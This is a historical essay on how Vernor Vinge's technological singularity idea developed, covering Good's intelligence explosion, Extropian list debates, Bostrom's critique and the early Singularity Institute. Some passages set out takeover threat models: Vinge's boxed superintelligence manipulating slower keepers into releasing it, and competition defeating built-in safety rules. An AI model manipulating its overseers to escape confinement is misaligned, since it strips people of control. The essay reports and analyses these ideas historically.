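# How the singularity idea moved from science fiction into AI research, forecasting and safety after 1993

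## What Vinge argued in 1993, and the fiction and theory behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology creates minds more intelligent than human ones, and after which people can no longer predict what will happen. The term in this sense comes from Vernor Vinge (died 2024), a science fiction writer who was also a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University. He used it briefly in a 1983 magazine column and at length in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The idea later moved from science fiction into AI research, technology companies, forecasting and safety policy.

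Writers often use several related terms loosely. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, a rapid, runaway rise in intelligence that begins when machines can design better machines. Recursive self-improvement is the process that drives it, in which an AI system improves the AI that makes the next improvement. Vinge's Singularity is broader, because he thought superhuman intelligence might also come from computer networks, brain interfaces or biology. Later writers often dropped that distinction. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, uses "the Singularity" as another name for Good's explosion.

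### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" first appears in connection with technology in an obituary of John von Neumann, who helped to found computer science and game theory. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Human affairs as we know them could not continue beyond it. Ulam's one sentence is the only record of the conversation, and he gave no date for it and did not mention intelligent machines. Vinge saw this and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Von Neumann's 1955 Fortune essay on the dangers of technology, *Can we survive technology*, supports that reading, since the crisis he described there came from technology outgrowing the space and political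 organisation available to it.

Von Neumann came close to the other half of the idea elsewhere, in 1949 lectures quoted by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI. He said that automata below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler automata, while those above it could build ones more complex than themselves, and that this process could become "explosive". In a 1951 talk that Muehlhauser also quotes, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly and at some stage to take control.

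Good stated the argument for runaway machine intelligence in the form now usually cited. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

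This argument relies mostly on its definition, which implies that a machine that beats every human engineer can design something better than a human engineer could. The definition doesn't imply that the machine can design something better than itself, or that the tenth round of improvement will be as easy as the first. Good's short passage doesn't establish either step, and philosophers later tried to supply the missing arguments.

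Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and declined to guess what principles its successors would use. But Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that an intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

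### A problem for novelists

Vinge came to the subject as a writer trying to work out plots. According to *A tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), he wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, while still in high school, and it was published four years later. In *Singularity*, Olson describes the hero as a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory who has been raised to human intelligence by a computer and mostly wants to read.

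The term came twenty years later. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge said he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that if anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be different in ways people could not know, because the creative drive would no longer come from people. He turned this idea into a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and complained that to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, a writer now needed a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

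Ten years later, Vinge made the same complaint part of his case. He wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate from real technology, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon. Their difficulty is weak evidence about machines, since a novelist's failure to imagine a future is a poor guide to what engineers will manage to build. It may help explain why science-fiction readers were receptive to the idea.

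His novels kept that audience aware of the idea. *The Peace War* (1984) and *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) earned Hugo nominations, and *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) won the award, according to Blaschke's introduction to an interview with him. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a group of scientists unknowingly set off the Blight, which SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes as an entity that destroys every sentient culture in its path. By then, other writers were using the word and had started to change its meaning. In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Marc Stiegler credited Vinge with the Singularity but explained it as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. That is closer to von Neumann's remark than to Vinge's idea, in which superhuman minds were the essential part.

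### The steps of the 1993 paper

Vinge began with four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He took the number of routes as another reason for confidence that superhuman intelligence would emerge. But he said that the first three depend in large part on better hardware, so all three could fail if hardware didn't improve enough.

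Vinge also based his date largely on hardware. Because computers had improved steadily for decades, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge committed to a range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike later forecasters, he put no probability on this range. He expected software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain.

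Vinge reported on an August 1992 workshop, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where participants disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain's computing power. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which was almost exactly Vinge's own range. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Closing a thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings of computing power, and closing a ten-billionfold gap takes about thirty-three. At an illustrative rate of one doubling every eighteen months, the first gap would close around 2007 and the second around 2042.

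Next came the runaway. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which has to try each change out in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would leave humans behind by a comparable distance, and Vinge saw no reason why they would not go on to create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he talked about the aftermath in terms of months or days. Before it, people would see automation take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. (He allowed that the second symptom might just be his own imagination failing with age.)

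Vinge called the event a singularity because it is the point where "our models must be discarded". The name combines a claim about the cause, superhuman intelligence, with a claim about the limits of human knowledge, and one could be true without the other. He himself said quite a lot about life after the singularity, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves.

He also described how the world would look if he was wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against the possibility of machine minds. If either was right, or if neurons really were as powerful as the second minority suspected, the Singularity might never come. In that case hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing new chips. People would own some very powerful machines, but nothing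 would ever "wake up". Vinge wrote that this would probably feel like a golden age and also be an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He admitted that he could not say precisely what the strong form would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak form, though he thought the strong form was the better guide to the world after the Singularity.

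Even the weak version was enough for Vinge's argument about control. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had also written in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat, but he thought people could use them safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge rejected both. On confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would get a year of thought for every half minute of the keepers' time, and Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually influence the keepers enough to be released. The analogy assumes that the machine wants to get out, which he didn't argue for.

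Vinge had a different objection to built-in rules, which depended on his claim about competition. He argued that a machine under rules strict enough to be safe would be clearly less able than one without them, so people competing with one another would favour the more dangerous model. He did not claim that such rules were impossible to write.

Vinge claimed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the advance merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. On this argument, no one has to aim at superintelligence, because each step towards it brings its own advantage. But Vinge gave little evidence for these claims. The only ban on intelligent machines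 he mentioned comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he did not examine any real case in which governments had tried to restrain a technology.

The symposium proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), include a transcript of the panel discussion, in which Moravec predicted that fully automated companies would end up competing with one another while humans lived in retirement. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, asked why the machines would have to compete. He suspected they would cooperate unless people programmed them to compete. Vinge answered that the first successful robots would probably be those whose creators had a motive for making them competitive. Later Carol Stoker, a NASA scientist who worked on exploring Mars, asked whether anyone wanted to go to a future where machines put humanity out of business. Krueger replied that people were competing to get to this place you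 don't want to go.

### Amplifying people instead

Vinge hoped for a gentler path, which he called intelligence amplification and discussed at length in the paper. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on human intelligence should be easier than first working out what a mind is and then constructing one. He claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, decision tools in which the user and the program guide each other, and, further in the future, direct links between nerves and silicon. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of everything on his list and might bring on the Singularity first.

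Vinge then withdrew this hope, saying he was sure only that his proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals' intelligence creates a rather sinister elite. Humans also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. Even if everything went well, a mind that kept growing for thousands of years would eventually have little in common with the person it started as. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the usual frame of good and evil.

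### What was new

Much of this had precedents. Muehlhauser lists two works from 1966, including D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, in which rival powers race to build superhuman computers. Good warned in 1970 that being ready to switch off the power would not be enough to keep control, and in 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz doubted that people could predict what an ultraintelligent machine would do. In his timeline, Muehlhauser cites Vinge's 1993 paper as further reading under two of these older ideas, the intelligence explosion and the unpredictability of what follows. He gives the paper its own entry only for the argument against physical confinement, and Good's warning is fairly close to that too.

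Vinge's contribution was mostly to combine existing ideas and change the conclusion. Good had allowed that the machine might be "docile". Vinge rejected this, writing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also tied the runaway growth in intelligence to a hardware trend that anyone could follow, and to a date many of his readers would live to see. Good's readers could conclude that humanity needed this invention and had to handle it carefully, but Vinge argued that competition would bring it about whatever people did, and that they could influence only how it started.

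### From a NASA symposium to free copies

The paper's setting contributed a lot to its later influence. Vision-21 was a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland who wanted room for speculative ideas. They held their 1993 symposium at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. According to NASA's foreword, the organisers looked for keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields. They invited Vinge because of his double career, which might have counted against him at an ordinary engineering conference. His paper opens the featured section of the proceedings, which also cover rocket engine simulation and space habitats.

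Some of the engineers took up the half of Vinge's talk about amplifying human intelligence rather than the half about superintelligence. According to the note-taker in Vinge's own workshop, people there discussed computers as tools for sculptors and who would have access to the Internet. But notes from a workshop that Moravec led the next day already use the term "Technological Singularity", with credit to Vinge, for the point at which machines become more intelligent than their makers.

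NASA's catalogue record dates the *Vision 21* proceedings to December 1993 and marks them for public distribution. A slightly changed version of Vinge's paper came out that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine descended from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and reached readers beyond those of the NASA proceedings. Elon University's collection of early predictions about the Internet includes an excerpt from a 1995 *Wired* piece in which Vinge explained the term "singularity".

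The notice at the top of the paper probably mattered as much as either publication. It allowed anyone to copy, translate and distribute the whole article in any medium, so long as the notice stayed on. Moravec's robotics pages at Carnegie Mellon University carry a copy under the title *Technological Singularity*, and the computer engineering department of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok hosts another. Decades later the AI news site The Decoder reprinted *The Coming Technological Singularity* in full. These copies show that the paper was easy to get, but not that engineers read it or believed it. An engineer who came across one found a numbered NASA publication that suggested projects a computer science department could start immediately. Its reference list included Moravec and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky alongside Larry Niven and Greg Bear. The paper was also free to forward, which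 suited the mailing lists where people first argued over it in detail.

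## The mailing lists that first argued over the idea

The most important mailing list belonged to the Extropians, a movement within transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Max More, a philosopher, started the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell in 1990. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the email list to 1991 and the first conferences to 1992. Bell, posting as T0Morrow (1997), told the list he had coined "extropy" in January 1988 while reading about entropy, because he wanted a word for movement towards greater information. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) widened the term to cover a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. An Extropian was anyone who tried to increase these.

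A cover story in The Observer (1995) described a group that mixed the free-market economics of Friedrich Hayek and the ideas of Ayn Rand with Nietzsche, comic books, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them). Members had their own handshake and a greeting, "Upward and Outward!", and some had taken new names, including Max More, who was born Max O'Connor.

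Subscribers sent messages to one address, and everyone else on the list received them singly or in a digest. Replies usually quoted the disputed passage and answered it point by point. Rank mattered little. When More, the institute's president, posted a draft definition of extropy in 1999, the programmer Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) told him never to start by defining an idea as something it isn't, and offered his own wording.

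The mailing list suited debate about the singularity, which belonged to no university department. Judging the idea required some knowledge of chip design, economic growth, brains and AI research, which few academics had any reason to combine. On the list, an economist could challenge a programmer in the afternoon and have replies by the next morning, without going through an editor or referee.

The subscribers also shared enough assumptions to get past the usual first objection, which was doubt that anyone could build a machine with a human-equivalent mind. Vinge noticed in 1998 that most people in his earlier conversations had raised this doubt. Most of the people who debated him that year accepted that this was possible and attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The argument could therefore go further than it would in front of a general audience, but most participants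 already believed that such machines were coming.

Subscribers had agreed to keep the list's early discussions private, and although some messages from 1996 and 1997 are now online, most messages from the first five years are missing. It is therefore hard to say who first raised Vinge's idea on the list, or how people received it.

### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky put the case for a runaway in its simplest form in 1996, in an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* and, more briefly, in a message to the list that November. He began from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles about every two years while human researchers do the work. Suppose that computers come to match those researchers and take over the job. They need two years for the next doubling. The new machines think twice as fast, so they get through another two years' worth of research in one calendar year. The doubling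 after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The total time is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the time remaining always equals the length of the last doubling. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, after which computing speed is, in theory, infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, but Vinge said in 1998 that he had never claimed anything would become infinite.

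The result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each one takes one and a half times as much thinking as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which adds up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years, as it did with human researchers, and no runaway occurs. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows down.

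The arithmetic also assumes that all of the work speeds up along with the processors. Suppose a factory needs three months to make each new generation of chips, however fast the designers think. Speed could then double no more than once every three months, which rules out infinite speed. But it would still approach a sixteenfold increase every year.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked at Oxford, gave the general rule in a survey of growth models that More and Vita-More (2013) included in their anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own size raised to some power, it reaches infinity in a finite time whenever that power is above one. A power of exactly one gives exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. Yudkowsky's arithmetic amounts to a power of two. Sandberg thought such models could still be useful, since they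 might describe growth well until some factor outside the model stopped it.

Sandberg's survey also includes an earlier model, published in 1985 by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which machines join the community of computer scientists and so shorten the time it takes computing power per dollar to double. At one level of spending on AI, the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending, it still takes only about eleven years.

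Subscribers to the list quickly objected to Yudkowsky's version. On the afternoon of 17 November 1996, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two subjective years. That evening another subscriber answered the first point, writing that the scenario starts from computers that already match human intelligence, so greater speed is enough from then on. The next morning Eugene Leitl (1996) also rejected the starting premise that computer power doubles every two years, arguing that progress came in jumps and memory bandwidth was hardly rising.

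Hanson's other point was about the most important assumption, and he returned to it in September 1998. He called Yudkowsky's essay the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, then compared it with history. The human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time for computer hardware had not shrunk to match. He believed the number of people working on hardware had also grown without a matching drop in the doubling time, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. He didn't think anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if companies doubled their hardware researchers the next year.

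Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that he had meant the passage only as an introduction to positive feedback. He wrote that as a scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still considered it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

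### The discussion of September 1998

This exchange took place during the list's most organised attempt to test Vinge's idea. Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anything to be examined properly, so he limited the subject to Vinge's own concept. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) reports that he invited 34 people to comment in writing and that 13 did. Vinge replied, and anyone could join a debate on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

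Hanson had invited Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and Gunther Stent, whose forecast of an end to progress Vinge had cited. None of them is among the thirteen who commented. Those who did were a few science fiction writers and mostly people already active in transhumanist circles, including Hanson himself. Their comments were quite critical of Vinge, but they don't show what established AI researchers or economists thought of his ideas.

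### Predicting what comes after

Nick Bostrom, a young philosopher, contributed the most influential of the comments. He complained in 1998 that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things. These were verticality, a time when technology develops extremely fast; superintelligence, here meaning the creation of superhuman AI; and unpredictability, a point beyond which people can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. It was unclear, for example, whether a singularity would have happened if machines surpassed people and technology raced ahead, but people could still foresee the results. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* presents Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* as a response to ideas he first met as a transhumanist.

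Bostrom objected mainly to the claim of unpredictability. He considered it a very strong claim because it implies that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible to get, not just scarce now. Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate how present actions would affect the world afterwards. The claim conflicts with Vinge's own paper, in which he argued that people could still influence how the event started. That advice makes sense only if some ways of starting predictably turn out better than others.

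Bostrom thought that people could predict a good deal. He argued that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. People might predict much more from the machine's values, because its builders could influence them and its technology would give it great power to rearrange the world to fit them. A forecaster therefore needed to work out which values the builders were likely to hold and what a world that maximised those values would look like. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because events, once started along a particular track, would continue to its end.

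He rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose a worthier purpose. He thought this tendency was at most a fact about human psychology, which a machine need not share. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

Much of the later argument for AI safety is already here: a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, and the machine won't change its deepest goals and will reshape everything within reach to suit them. (Good had written about a machine pursuing a pointless goal as early as 1970.) But Bostrom was not yet worried in 1998. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build the bench-maker, and he thought a machine would get unintended values only if its builders made a serious mistake. Later safety researchers argued that this mistake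 is easy to make and hard to notice.

Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite view at the time. He expected superintelligent minds to be better than people at discovering what is truly good. He also thought imposing human goals on them was dangerous, because a machine could come to interpret an order like "serve humans" in ways nobody intended.

The physicist Michael Nielsen also challenged the claim of unpredictability, arguing that a prediction need not be certain to be useful. Nobody knew for sure who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence strongly favoured Clinton over Dole. Nielsen added that no machine, however clever, could send signals faster than light or perfectly copy unknown quantum states. Physicists had worked out the second limit only in 1982, from principles they had known for decades.

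Hal Finney addressed the common analogy that humans will be to superhuman minds as insects are to humans. He wrote that a butterfly's model of the world contains little more than flowers and threats, but the butterfly correctly treats humans as something to avoid. People might likewise get a few simple things right about minds far beyond their own.

Vinge had used a goldfish in place of the insect. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, he argued, and a mind with general language and reasoning can follow an explanation of almost anything, given enough time and detail. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge's fans regularly rebuked those who tried, he said, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

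Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. His intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. He also described a superhuman that people could partly imagine, a creature whose conscious mind was no deeper than a human's but drew on extraordinarily good intuition. The reduced position was much easier to defend, but it gave up the opaque wall that had made the idea so striking to novelists.

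### Why would progress speed up?

Hanson then turned to timing. He wrote on 7 September that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become unimaginable after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which he thought was only decades away. Hanson called this a radical claim that few people endorsed, and wanted to see the analysis behind it.

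Vinge mostly repeated his 1993 analogy, in which fast machines would outpace humans much as humans had outpaced evolution. Hanson restated this as a rule that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and offered two historical counterexamples. Progress had accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, though human brains ran no faster, and computers had become enormously faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

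In reply to the second point, Finney suggested that computers might still have been too weak to matter, and would begin to matter once their total power exceeded that of human brains. Hanson granted that this was plausible but thought it implied an economy that doubled perhaps every two years, which he doubted was fast enough to be the singularity Vinge had in mind. That would still be far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so the two men disagreed partly about how much change counts as a singularity.

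Hanson had already identified the assumption behind Yudkowsky's arithmetic in his written comment. He wrote that people imagine an engineer redesigning itself to be 1 per cent smarter and suppose that the next 1 per cent will be just as hard. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and extra years of schooling eventually add less. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without accelerating the improvement of chips, because the design problems had become harder too. He also noted that raising the world's output once, as cheaper thinking would, is different from making it grow faster every year afterwards.

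More had different doubts. He was confident that human-level AI would arrive, but not that superintelligence would quickly follow. Humans already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and the scientists who study the mind had not managed to raise it. A very fast AI would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and a community of researchers could match some of its speed by dividing up the work. But this comparison overlooks that developers might be able to rewrite an AI and test the new version in something like an afternoon, which scientists can't do with a brain.

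According to More, even a sudden leap in intelligence would change the world gradually, because a superintelligence would need money, factories and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised their work enough to become visibly more productive. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought the idea of an overnight transformation came more naturally to computer scientists than to economists.

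Vinge never produced the analysis that Hanson wanted, but he did rank the outcomes he thought likely. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge distinguished between a hard and a soft takeoff, where "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If he had to bet, he put a very hard takeoff first, arising from a network of many small processors. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with the gentle merging of people and machines into a global organism that Gregory Stock had described in his book *Metaman*. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, which he thought much safer. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race in which each side believed that the first to reach superintelligence would win for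 good.

Vinge paired the outcome he ranked second with a rule he half-jokingly called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, each doubling of hardware power improves the best achievable software by the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in hardware gives only linear improvement in software. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but he suggested a way to tell. He would bet on stagnation if programmers kept to ordinary engineering, but thought the singularity was probably on its way if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. Neural networks, which engineers train rather than write line by line, later fit that description fairly well.

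### Everyone's own singularity

Hanson had chosen Vinge's concept to keep the discussion focused, but on 11 September he complained that many people preferred to discuss their own versions. He had hoped to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, so someone had to supply a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. Hanson would have settled for general agreement that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis.

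After reading Vinge's message of 16 September, Hanson gave up. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans. In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about when and how fast those changes would come, but they were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them. This was a little unfair to Vinge, who had offered reasons in 1993 and repeated one of them in his replies, but Hanson was right that the most alarming part of the idea had the least argument behind it.

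Participants kept offering new definitions. Damien Sullivan proposed that the singularity had already happened, since companies routinely build things that no single person understands. Mike Lorrey thought it would always be in the future, like a horizon, because people's ability to imagine the next step would grow along with everything else. Several participants compared the idea to religious hopes for the end of the world.

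Yudkowsky summed up the confusion in a parody of the King James Bible, in which each man sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. The economist sees a rapid but knowable revolution, the nanotechnologist sees complete control over matter, and Yudkowsky himself sees intelligence tearing down the foundations of the world. On the last day of the discussion, Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the remaining questions by tossing a coin.

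### From believers to activists

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who simply believes in the concept of the singularity. Yudkowsky wanted to use the word for a movement and, as the Alignment Forum quotes him, asked Plus for ownership of it "and was granted it".

By September 1998, Yudkowsky had come to think he could bring about the singularity himself, and in a reply to Hanson that month he gave this as a personal reason for believing in it. Given computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he expected to have a machine with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

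Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, made action part of the definition of a Singularitarian, who now had to believe that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology was desirable and work towards it. He put rough numbers on this requirement, counting help given when a chance came along as 25 per cent, looking for chances as 50 per cent, and planning and creating them as 80 per cent.

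He set two other conditions. Singularitarians had to treat the singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology, and keep any religious meaning they saw in it separate. They also had to want it for everyone, so a person who hoped to become the first superhuman and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify, even if the plan would produce a singularity.

Yudkowsky was much less strict about what the singularity was. People could join whether they expected only very rapid economic growth or thought the whole planet would become a computer, because he believed they should all be doing roughly the same things in the meantime. The disagreement that had defeated Hanson's discussion therefore mattered less to the movement. In 2000 Yudkowsky admitted that for many Singularitarians activism might consist of waiting for something to do, and hoped the creation of the Singularity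 Institute would change this. Some later writers again used "Singularitarian" for anyone who predicts a singularity.

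## How the Singularity Institute turned from speeding up AI to making it safe

Nine months before he published those principles, Yudkowsky had opened a second mailing list, for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". In his announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that people kept complaining that members of the Extropians list rarely discussed what to do now, that none of them had the resources to do it, and that too many posts were poor. He therefore vetted every applicant. He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, science fiction authors and AI researchers. Because the movement had more brains than money, he was ready to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

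When the list opened on 11 April 1999, subscribers could not debate whether a future was desirable in principle, and could mention philosophy, ethics and morality only briefly. Yudkowsky considered these questions legitimate but referred them back to the Extropians. Two years later, his longest piece of writing was about what goals a superhuman machine should have.

### A race against nanotechnology

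On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had a plan for reaching the singularity, with 2010 as the target date (*SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky 2000). The plan centred on a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that a mind was too complex for any one team to write. He proposed that volunteers develop the core design as open-source software, which anyone can read and improve, as other volunteers had done with the Linux operating system. To draw in more people, he wanted to start an industry whose first products would help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. Companies would adopt these tools to save money, some of their programmers would improve the shared design,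 and the better tools would speed up the next round of work. A nonprofit would then run the finished seed AI on rented supercomputers.

He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start and that $300,000 would fund the project for three years, with two programmers including himself. In 1998 he had asked for something on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and he conceded that two programmers were unlikely to produce a singularity. He hoped that foundations would pay at first and Silicon Valley millionaires later.

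He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could kill everyone. He estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others came first: nanotechnology around 2010, AI around 2020, and the copying of human minds into computers around 2040. He thought money and effort could speed up AI fairly easily, but that copying minds would be harder to accelerate. So he wanted to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to have something intelligent enough to prevent a war fought with those weapons.

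Yudkowsky was already trying to prevent human extinction when he wanted to build AI as fast as possible, but he expected the danger to come from something other than AI. He wrote that people couldn't afford to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". He also wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed, if necessary by moving the open-source project to Australia or China.

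The case for haste depended on the forecast dates. Yudkowsky had started from Drexler's forecast of 2015 and moved the date earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He admitted that he found it hard to picture how the war would begin. The weapons he feared had not appeared by 2010 and have not appeared since.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its purpose on tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources, so a private team could design it without an industry or open-source volunteers. The institute therefore began with a more direct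 route to superintelligence than the one in the plan.

### Why good goals seemed to come free

Yudkowsky was at first confident that a superintelligence would be moral. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled being asked how he knew this. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, so it seemed obvious to him that a far greater intelligence would have far better ethics.

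He had also built a more formal argument in 1997, which *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reconstructs in order to attack. If life has no meaning, the argument went, every outcome is worth zero and it makes no difference what anyone does. That possibility therefore drops out of the calculation, leaving only the possibility that life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so people needed a superintelligence to find it for them. If the machine wiped out humanity, then either that was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and there could be no objection to building it.

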